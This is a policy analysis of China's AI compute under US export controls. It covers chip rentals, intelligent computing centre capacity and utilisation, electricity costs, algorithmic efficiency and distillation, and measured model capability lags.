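Rogelberg cites the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate that American sites provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance accounts for most of that, with the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. If those 60,000 were the entire 13%, China would be renting about 460,000 Blackwells worldwide. Counted as B300s, they would equal nearly 1.6 million H100s, almost twice Huawei's expected production for the year. But the ByteDance figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000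 chips, so the worldwide total is very rough. Some of the American capacity may also serve TikTok's US business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, rather than Chinese AI research.

The United States might benefit from tolerating these rentals. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested in May that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily at home. If the new rule pushes some of these companies into American data centres, the United States would gain the visibility that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and could cut off their access quickly in a crisis. But until it did, ByteDance could train models on the chips and keep the weights.

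Extending export controls to remote access would probably take an act of Congress. The House has passed a bill from the Republican congressman Michael Lawler that would do this, but the Senate has not. Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

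## China's intelligent computing centres

The Chinese government calls a data centre built for AI work an intelligent computing centre. By official count, these centres had a capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. One EFLOPS is a million trillion operations a second, about what 1,000 H100s can do with 16-bit numbers. One PFLOPS is a thousandth of that, about what one H100 can do.

Intelligent computing centres combine general-purpose processors with AI chips, and many also offer customers data and ready-made models. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) distinguishes them from ordinary data centres and supercomputing centres. Ordinary data centres run websites, databases and business software on general-purpose processors. Supercomputing centres mainly run scientific simulations,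 which often need 64-bit precision. The LineShine machine at Shenzhen's supercomputing centre has no separate AI chips, according to Dongarra (2026).

### Who builds them, and where

Local governments, state telecom operators and internet companies build most of the centres. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, gives examples of each in its 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure. Wuhan's centre, which opened in 2021, has a capacity of 400 PFLOPS, or about 400 H100s. China Mobile's cluster in Harbin has a capacity of 6.93 EFLOPS. Alibaba offers clusters that can grow to 100,000 chips, and ByteDance is building large centres in Inner Mongolia and Anhui.

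Since 2022 the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan has steered new centres towards eight hubs. Four serve large urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, where power is cheap. Solar electricity in the west can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. The plan was to send work that can wait, such as training, to the west and keep urgent work near its users.

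CGTN (2026) reports that more than 80% of China's AI capacity is in the eight hubs. The hubs include China's richest cities, so most of this capacity has not necessarily moved west. Based on figures in Gulf Daily News (2026), Guizhou had about 174 EFLOPS of AI capacity in July, or 8% of the national total.

### Announced, installed, usable and used

News reports often treat a planned centre and a busy one as the same thing. At least four different quantities can go by the name of capacity:

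| Capacity | What it includes | Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Everything a government or company says it will build | 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 |
| Installed | Chips in place | 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026 |
| Usable | Installed chips with power, a network and working software | No national figure |
| Used | Chips that are running customers' jobs | No national figure |

China aims to have 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030 (TechNode, 2026). Announced capacity can far exceed usable capacity. Only 13.6% of China Mobile's AI projects for 2026 were running by November, mainly because the others were waiting for substations, according to *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026).

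Suppose a city announces 10,000 chips, installs 6,000 and gets 5,000 working, and customers rent the working chips half the time. On average, 2,500 chips are in use. CAICT considers 40–50% of peak speed a good result for a cluster, so at 40% the city gets as much computing as 1,000 chips would provide at full speed, a tenth of what it announced.

MIIT publishes a utilisation rate, which was 71.4% in June. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls it the rate for "computing facilities", but CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) says it counts racks. A glossary from the Beijing Municipal Government defines such a rate as racks in use divided by total racks, so a rack full of idle AI chips can count as used. The rate also covers ordinary data centres.

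### How officials arrive at an EFLOPS figure

According to CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), the think tank made its early estimates by multiplying the number of AI chips shipped each year by their average speed, then adding up the results for the last six years. This method counts chips from the day they ship, even if they sit in a warehouse, and at their original speed, even if they are five years old.

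CAICT converted the speeds to 32-bit arithmetic, but its recent figures use 16-bit arithmetic. This makes a great difference because an H100 performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as ordinary 32-bit ones. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gives MIIT's figure for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS. Gu reports that the market research firm IDC estimated 725.3 EFLOPS for the same year. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

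| Date | EFLOPS | Number format | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | Not stated, probably 32-bit | Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| 2024 | 725 | Not stated, probably 16-bit | Gu |
| June 2025 | 788 | 16-bit | CAICT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Not stated | Global Times |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 16-bit | CGTN |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Not stated | CCTV News |

China's capacity grew 2.8-fold from June 2025 to June 2026. Comparing the table's figures without accounting for their different formats would give a misleading 24-fold increase over 18 months.

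Newer chips make the problem worse because a local government could truthfully advertise several different capacities for the same system. Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, describes a Huawei system of 1,024 Ascend 950s that reaches one EFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and two with 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it would reach about half an EFLOPS.

### Converting 2,185 EFLOPS into H100s

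Dividing the total processing performance (TPP) behind an official figure by that of one H100 gives the number of H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = (trillions of operations per second × bits) / 15,824

The June figure of 2,185 EFLOPS is 2.185 billion trillion operations a second. If these are 16-bit operations, the most likely reading, the figure equals the computing power of 2.2 million H100s. For 8-bit operations, the equivalent is 1.1 million H100s, and for 4-bit, 550,000. If the figure counts sparsity, a shortcut that doubles a chip's advertised speed, each equivalent would be half as large.

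Chip production provides a rough check. The increase of 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026 equals about 600,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese designers make about 550,000 H100-equivalents in half a year, so the increase is plausible if some foreign chips also arrived. The increase of 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025, or about 810,000 H100s, is harder to explain, because all the chips Huawei made that year equalled 630,000 H100s at most. Either China installed many foreign chips in those six months, or the National Data Administration, which published the later figure, counts more generously than CAICT.

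If the 2030 target also uses 16-bit numbers, it corresponds to 9.9 million H100s. That is less than half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

### Idle capacity since 2024

Reports of a glut began while the building boom was still under way. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processor capacity. That figure covers general-purpose processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). The Strategist puts utilisation at some western data centres as low as 20–30%.

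None of these figures is a national average for AI chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call it "lazy" to assume that China's data centres are empty, and note that published estimates of total capacity differ 15-fold. Some local centres are also busy, such as Ningbo's, where CAICT reports that customers use over 80% of the capacity. But CAICT also says that use varies widely and that underuse is a particular problem at centres led by local governments. It has little reason to exaggerate this problem, because its own ministry promotes the policy.

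Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. The glut began because officials wanted higher investment and growth figures, and construction raised those figures even if the centres attracted no customers. Xi Jinping has publicly asked whether every province needs to develop AI and computing power.

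Many of the centres were also too small to train a large general model, which CAICT says takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips. Many local centres have around 100 PFLOPS, about as much as 100 H100s. That is enough to adapt a small model for a hospital or a factory, but few cities had many customers for this. By June 2026, China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

Mixing different chips in one cluster reduces the usable capacity further. If a cluster has 900 fast chips and 100 that are half as fast, and every chip gets an equal share of a training job, the fast chips must wait for the slow ones in every round. The cluster then does the work of only 500 fast chips, compared with 900 if the slow ones were switched off. Engineers can give the slow chips less work, but chips from different makers also need different kernels and communication libraries.

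Distance from users matters little for chatbots. CAICT says that data can travel between the hubs in about 20 milliseconds, while users wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer. The delay matters more for robots or live speech. Moving large datasets is a bigger obstacle, since a petabyte takes more than nine days to transfer over a link of 10 gigabits a second. The Strategist adds that remote centres lacked fibre-optic cables and struggled to attract skilled staff.

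### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 the complaint changed from a lack of customers to a lack of good chips. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) attributes the surge in demand to AI agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots because they work through many steps. But Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that less advanced capacity remained underused. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), a Shanghai network executive says that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time".

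Both can exist because customers need particular chips. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up 800 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. A centre with older servers has to split the model among several of them, and the service will be slow if the links between the servers are slow.

The shortage has restarted construction on a larger scale than before. The city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 PFLOPS in the second half of 2026 (Deng, 2026, *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI*), more than its entire AI capacity at the end of 2024. *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (China Daily, 2026) reports that China Mobile plans to spend over 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) on compute in 2027 and is building gigawatt-scale sites.

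### Trading compute, vouchers and consolidation

The government wants to connect the centres into one national market. A customer would describe a job, and a platform would find spare chips to run it, wherever they were. A national platform for monitoring and dispatch had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS by March 2026, about 72% of the total. The government plans to have common standards in place by 2026 and to connect public computing resources nationwide by 2028.

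Connecting a centre to a platform does not guarantee it customers. Wuxi's platform linked 20 centres with a combined 3,555 PFLOPS, but when CAICT described it in 2025, it had served 17 companies and arranged sales of only 24 million yuan (about $3.4 million).

A market for computing power works best for small, separate jobs. Combining distant centres to train one model is much harder, though telecom operators have made progress. China Unicom trained a model across sites up to 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95% of the speed of a single cluster. That test used specially designed links, so it does not show that a platform could do the same with dozens of small centres that use different chips.

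Compute vouchers give companies a discount on rented capacity. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for them, according to Lian (2026). At an illustrative price of 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for about 570 chips running all year. Hohhot's AI capacity is equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, so the vouchers can help local start-ups but cannot fill the city's data centres. Richer cities such as Beijing and Shanghai offer more generous vouchers, which draws customers away from western China.

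Beijing has also tried to limit new construction. The Strategist reports a minimum utilisation target of 60% and a ban on new large data centres in cities where utilisation of existing ones is below 50%. If officials measure utilisation by racks filled, as MIIT does, a city can meet the target by filling its racks with servers that nobody uses.

### Domestic chips in state-funded centres

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case. The same month, local governments began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

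These measures guarantee Huawei and its Chinese competitors a market, and they protect state centres from a future American ban. They don't prevent a private company such as ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in a centre without state money. They may also make the shortage worse. Huawei's Ascend 910C was sold out by August 2026, so each one that a local government buys for a centre with few customers leaves one fewer for AI laboratories that would use it fully.

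### How far cheap electricity helps

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's expanding power supply as a possible way to narrow the gap with the United States. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the United States.

Chinese AI chips need the extra power. By the specifications that Blablová and Rahman list, a 910C performs about 1.07 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt, an H100 1.41 trillion and Nvidia's B200 2.25 trillion. The 910C therefore uses 2.1 times as much electricity as the B200 for the same work. The table shows what it costs to supply one H100-equivalent for a year, if the data centre uses twice as much power as its chips:

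| Chip and location | Electricity per year | Price per kWh | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, United States | 7,700 kWh | 9 cents (illustrative) | $690 |
| 910C, eastern China | 16,100 kWh | 6 cents | $970 |
| 910C, western China | 16,100 kWh | 2.7 cents | $440 |

The western price is for the cheapest solar power, which is not available at night, so most centres will pay more. Still, cheap power and subsidies can roughly offset the cost of the 910C's inefficiency.

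Savings on electricity cannot make up for the higher price of Chinese chips. At the prices that Epoch AI assumes, one H100-equivalent of 16-bit performance costs about $16,000 with Nvidia's B300 and $39,000 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Spread over five years, the difference is $4,600 a year, nearly five times the whole annual electricity bill for that performance in eastern China. *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Nuying Huang, 2026) also cites an analysis that identifies restricted access to advanced chips as the most serious cost burden.

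Electricity cannot make up for China's shortage of chips. China could easily power ten times as many Ascend chips as Huawei can make. At the 910C's efficiency, all the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need about 1.6 gigawatts, or 0.14% of China's electricity. Nvidia's output for the year would need about 14 gigawatts at 1,200 watts per chip.

Plentiful generation does not guarantee a quick grid connection, as China Mobile's wait for substations shows. Parts of western China waste more than 30% of their renewable output, while the grids around eastern data centres are under strain. Experts in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) recommend running less urgent computing jobs when renewable power is plentiful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China's new five-year plan explicitly links computing power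 to the electricity system, which the previous plan did not.

Huawei's customers currently have electricity but too few chips to use it. China's power supply would become a much greater advantage if American companies had chips but lacked the electricity to run them.

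## Whether efficient algorithms can replace chips

By one recent estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory with one twenty-fifth of its rival's chips could match the rival in under two years, but only if the rival did not adopt the same improvements.

### What counts as algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is about how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that reaches the same score with half as many operations is twice as efficient. Training can also become cheaper because chips cost less or spend less time idle. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁵ operations on H100s, at 35% utilisation and an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Three different changes would each halve its cost:

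| | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁵ | 8 million | $16 million |
| Algorithm twice as efficient | 5 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $8 million |
| Utilisation rises to 70% | 10²⁵ | 4 million | $8 million |
| Chip-hours at half the price | 10²⁵ | 8 million | $8 million |

A better algorithm or higher utilisation helps a laboratory that cannot get enough chips, because the same work then takes fewer chip-hours. A lower price does not help if no chips are available. Distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, saves compute by building on work that someone else has already done.

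### A 25-fold gap in hardware

Researchers combine chips and algorithms in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI paper, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, and more efficient algorithms multiplied that by 25.

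Suppose that one side has 25 times as much physical compute as the other, roughly Nvidia's lead over Huawei in production, and that efficiency improves sixfold a year.

| Time | Gap if only the smaller side improves | Gap if both sides improve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25-fold | 25-fold |
| 1 year | 4.2-fold | 25-fold |
| 22 months | None | 25-fold |
| 2 years | Smaller side leads 1.4-fold | 25-fold |

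If both sides improve, the smaller one still reaches the larger one's starting level after 22 months. By then the larger side has 625 times as much effective compute as the smaller side had at the start. Efficient algorithms can therefore make up for missing chips if the goal is to match an existing model, but not to overtake a rival who uses them too.

Few improvements stay private for long, but a short delay can matter. If the smaller side always learned of new methods six months late, the gap would be 61-fold instead of 25-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a large part of past gains to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It also mentions a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. Google researchers published both, so laboratories everywhere could use them. American companies have since become more secretive,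 while DeepSeek still publishes much of its work. This makes it more likely that the side with more chips also has the better private methods.

Some methods also help large users of computing power more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and finds that some improvements do little or even hurt in small training runs. Applying a single efficiency multiplier to everyone is therefore a simplification, and it probably overstates how much the side with fewer chips gains.

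### DeepSeek's three main economies

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a Chinese laboratory saving compute. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In most of its layers, a small router scores 256 sub-networks for each token and sends the token to eight of them. One further sub-network handles every token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as Llama 3, which has only 70 billion weights.

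Training V3 would have taken 18 times as many operations if every token had used all 671 billion weights. The saving is smaller than that, because a model that used all its weights for every token would also have performed better than V3. A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. At 8 bits each, V3's weights fill 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight H100s can hold. This memory requirement is a problem for China, where high-bandwidth memory is even scarcer than logic dies.

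DeepSeek's second technique reduces the need for memory. For each earlier token, V3 stores a short compressed list of numbers in each layer instead of full keys and values, and computes what it needs from that list. Its key-value cache uses about 70 kilobytes per token, or 9 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, compared with 43 gigabytes for a model of Llama 3's size. This mostly helps inference. Epoch AI estimates that multi-query attention, an older way to shrink the cache, saves nothing in training.

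The third way DeepSeek saves computing time is low-precision training. V3 does most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed of 16-bit ones. An 8-bit format can represent only 256 values, so DeepSeek gives each small block of numbers its own scale and adds up the results at higher precision. The number of operations stays the same, so this is not strictly a gain in algorithmic efficiency. It also needs a chip that supports such a format, which Huawei's Ascend 910C does not.

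### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours and cost $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. This covers the main training run, an extension to longer texts and the final fine-tuning. DeepSeek said explicitly that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and the cost of owning a cluster. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used would have cost about $61 million.

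It is fairer to compare V3's $5.6 million with the cost of another training run than with American companies' total spending on AI, the comparison many commentators made in early 2025. Anthropic put the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months after V3, at a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison (2025) published. If that meant $30 million, the stronger Claude model cost about five times as much as V3. At a sixfold gain each year, a fivefold difference equals about 11 months of ordinary progress, so V3's low cost did not break the trend.

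### The Chinese models of 2026

DeepSeek has since taken the same ideas much further. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion weights but uses only about 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes, according to an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Its cache uses about 890 bytes per token, so a 128,000-token conversation needs 0.11 gigabytes, compared with 9 gigabytes for V3. An update in October cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3.

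MiniMax, a Shanghai company, has found another way to use less HBM. Its M4 model moves the attention cache to solid-state drives (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). MiniMax says that M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second per Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300. Because this compares different models on different chips, it does not show that the 950DT is as fast as a GB300, and M4 would probably run faster on Nvidia's chip. But M4 is a good example of software replacing HBM, the component that Huawei finds hardest to get.

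Developers have disclosed much less about the compute used to train these models than DeepSeek did for V3. If V4.1-Flash was trained on 30 trillion tokens (an illustrative number) and used 16 billion weights for each, its training would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than V3's. But Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so not every Chinese laboratory is making its models smaller.

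### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, a statistical model could estimate the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together. They then related capability *C* to training compute *F*:

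*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each generation trained with a single recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, a year.

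This estimate is fragile because *k* comes from only twelve models, all from one company. The first Llama generation alone gives a fivefold yearly gain, the second fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical uncertainty included, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to 50-fold. At a fourfold yearly gain, algorithms would take 28 months to make up for a 25-fold hardware gap, compared with 13 months at a twentyfold gain.

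Other methods give different estimates, partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year. It contrasts this with an earlier estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, which covered only pretraining, the long first stage of training. A commenter on the piece objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for what they could do that later models could easily look efficient beside them. That weakens the figure as a measure of new ideas, but it may still describe the gains open to a follower, who can avoid the leader's waste.

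All these estimates predate 2026, when progress appears to have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to February 2026, the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. These data do not separate the effects of better algorithms and more compute, so they cannot replace the sixfold estimate, but they suggest it may now be too low.

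### Anthropic's account of its own training

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has the private data that outside researchers lack. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the prediction error of Anthropic's models going back to 2023. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The error fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

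Kaplan attributes most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years to algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

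Anthropic has not published the compute for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate a yearly efficiency gain from the curve. Prediction error also does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Three successive Sonnet models had the same error of 0.279, yet Anthropic's index of their capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. The company also has an interest in the subject, since it wants laws that apply above 10²⁶ operations to start at 10²⁵. Still, Kaplan's broad claim fits Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms account for slightly more than half of the yearly rise in capability.

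A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 33,000 H100s for 100 days at 35% utilisation. That equals some 65,000 Ascend 950DTs by total processing performance, or a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If a Chinese laboratory had Anthropic's methods and could get that many Ascends working together, it would not be short of chips to train such a model.

### Distillation

The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, but one who can only access the teacher over the internet usually gets just the text. DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to help produce about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on them.

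A distilled model can look far more efficient than it is. Suppose a teacher model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and a student model distilled from it matches its performance with 3 × 10²⁴. The student's developer used only 3% as much compute, but could not have done so without the teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress.

American companies say that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange for illustration, the total is about 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek's V3 learned from. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining,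 but it could help much more with reasoning and programming in the later stages of training, where a small amount of very good data can improve a model considerably.

A laboratory that relies on distillation also needs continued access to a better model. That model's developer can close accounts, hide the model's reasoning or keep its best model unreleased.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient

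Only some of DeepSeek's efficiency work looks like a response to export controls. DeepSeek went to unusual lengths to work around the slow links between its H800s. It wrote its own communication code, limited each token to experts on four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores for moving data. These measures raised utilisation but did not reduce the number of operations V3 needed.

The techniques that reduced the computing needed for training are older than the export controls. Google researchers were training large mixtures of experts in 2017. DeepSeek was not short of chips, because its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before October 2022. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western hardware.

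DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the best Chinese laboratories might need four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods were weaker and they used data less well. He also said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls had been in place for almost two years by then.

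Other Chinese developers say a shortage of compute holds them back. DeepSeek said in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more compute to research.

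An American example partly supports the scarcity argument. According to Chang and Hsiao, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says that her company leads with much less compute than its rivals by using it better. But Anthropic could still buy large numbers of the best chips. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that severe scarcity had the opposite effect in the past, because slow computers kept neural networks small and delayed new ideas. A moderate shortage probably encourages engineers to waste less. It is much less likely to help them discover methods that only work at large scale, since they lack the compute to test them.

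### Why efficient laboratories still want more chips

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A laboratory with the same staff as its rival but a 25th of the compute would make algorithmic progress 23% as fast. If the rival's efficiency grew sixfold a year, the laboratory's would grow only 1.5-fold, unless it could copy the rival. To keep up through its own research, it would need 14 times as much labour as the rival. AI agents could do some of that work, but they also need chips. These figures depend on assumed exponents, and V3's success suggests that followers do better than this by building on published work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*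 (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also assumes that investment in compute feeds algorithmic progress, so a shortage of chips slows algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute.

Kaplan makes a similar point about Anthropic. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with training runs below 10²⁶ operations, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A limit on the size of single runs would therefore leave many uses of a large stock of chips unrestricted.

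Inference can absorb the savings too. If a new method cuts the compute for a task by a factor of 2.5, total use falls only if customers run fewer than 2.5 times as many tasks. Chinese demand for compute surged in 2026 as agents spread, even while DeepSeek and others were making each token cheaper. A company with a fixed number of chips still clearly gains from greater efficiency, because it can serve more customers. But each additional chip also becomes more valuable, since it can do more useful work.

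DeepSeek itself is trying to get many more chips. Shan and Patel write that it "cannot buy the compute it needs". According to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang has told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority. He also told them he expects Huawei to begin delivering the chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. According to the analysis on 虎嗅网, the hardest part will probably be keeping ten thousand or more chips working together, and the full results will probably not be visible before 2028.

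## Do export controls preserve a lead in AI?

Chinese laboratories want more chips than they can get, but that alone does not make the American export controls a good policy. The case for the controls rests on four premises:

1. Building and running the leading AI models takes large amounts of compute.
2. China cannot replace the controlled chips and machines in the period that matters.
3. The United States and its allies can enforce the controls.
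4. The benefits exceed the costs, which include lost sales, faster substitution, strained alliances and retaliation.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be 41%. But a premise can be partly true, and controls that keep out two-thirds of the chips may still be worth having if they have few downsides.

### Measuring the gap in months

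A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first performed equally well. To find it, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), puts models on one scale much as Ho and colleagues did. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI estimated the models' capability scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving five fields equal weight. A model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

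V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. PortBench is the better evidence because developers cannot train on a test they have never seen, even by accident. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, but it chose its tests before it knew the results.

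CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. Epoch AI has its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lags for GLM-5.2 below are based on the models' release dates.

| Chinese model | Released | Level with | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of 2023–2025 | – | – | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
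| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | CAISI |

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming web pages in tests by Arena, which asks people which of two answers they prefer. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also failed in all 41 attempts to use a browser flaw to run its own code on a target. The best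 American models succeeded about 20 times.

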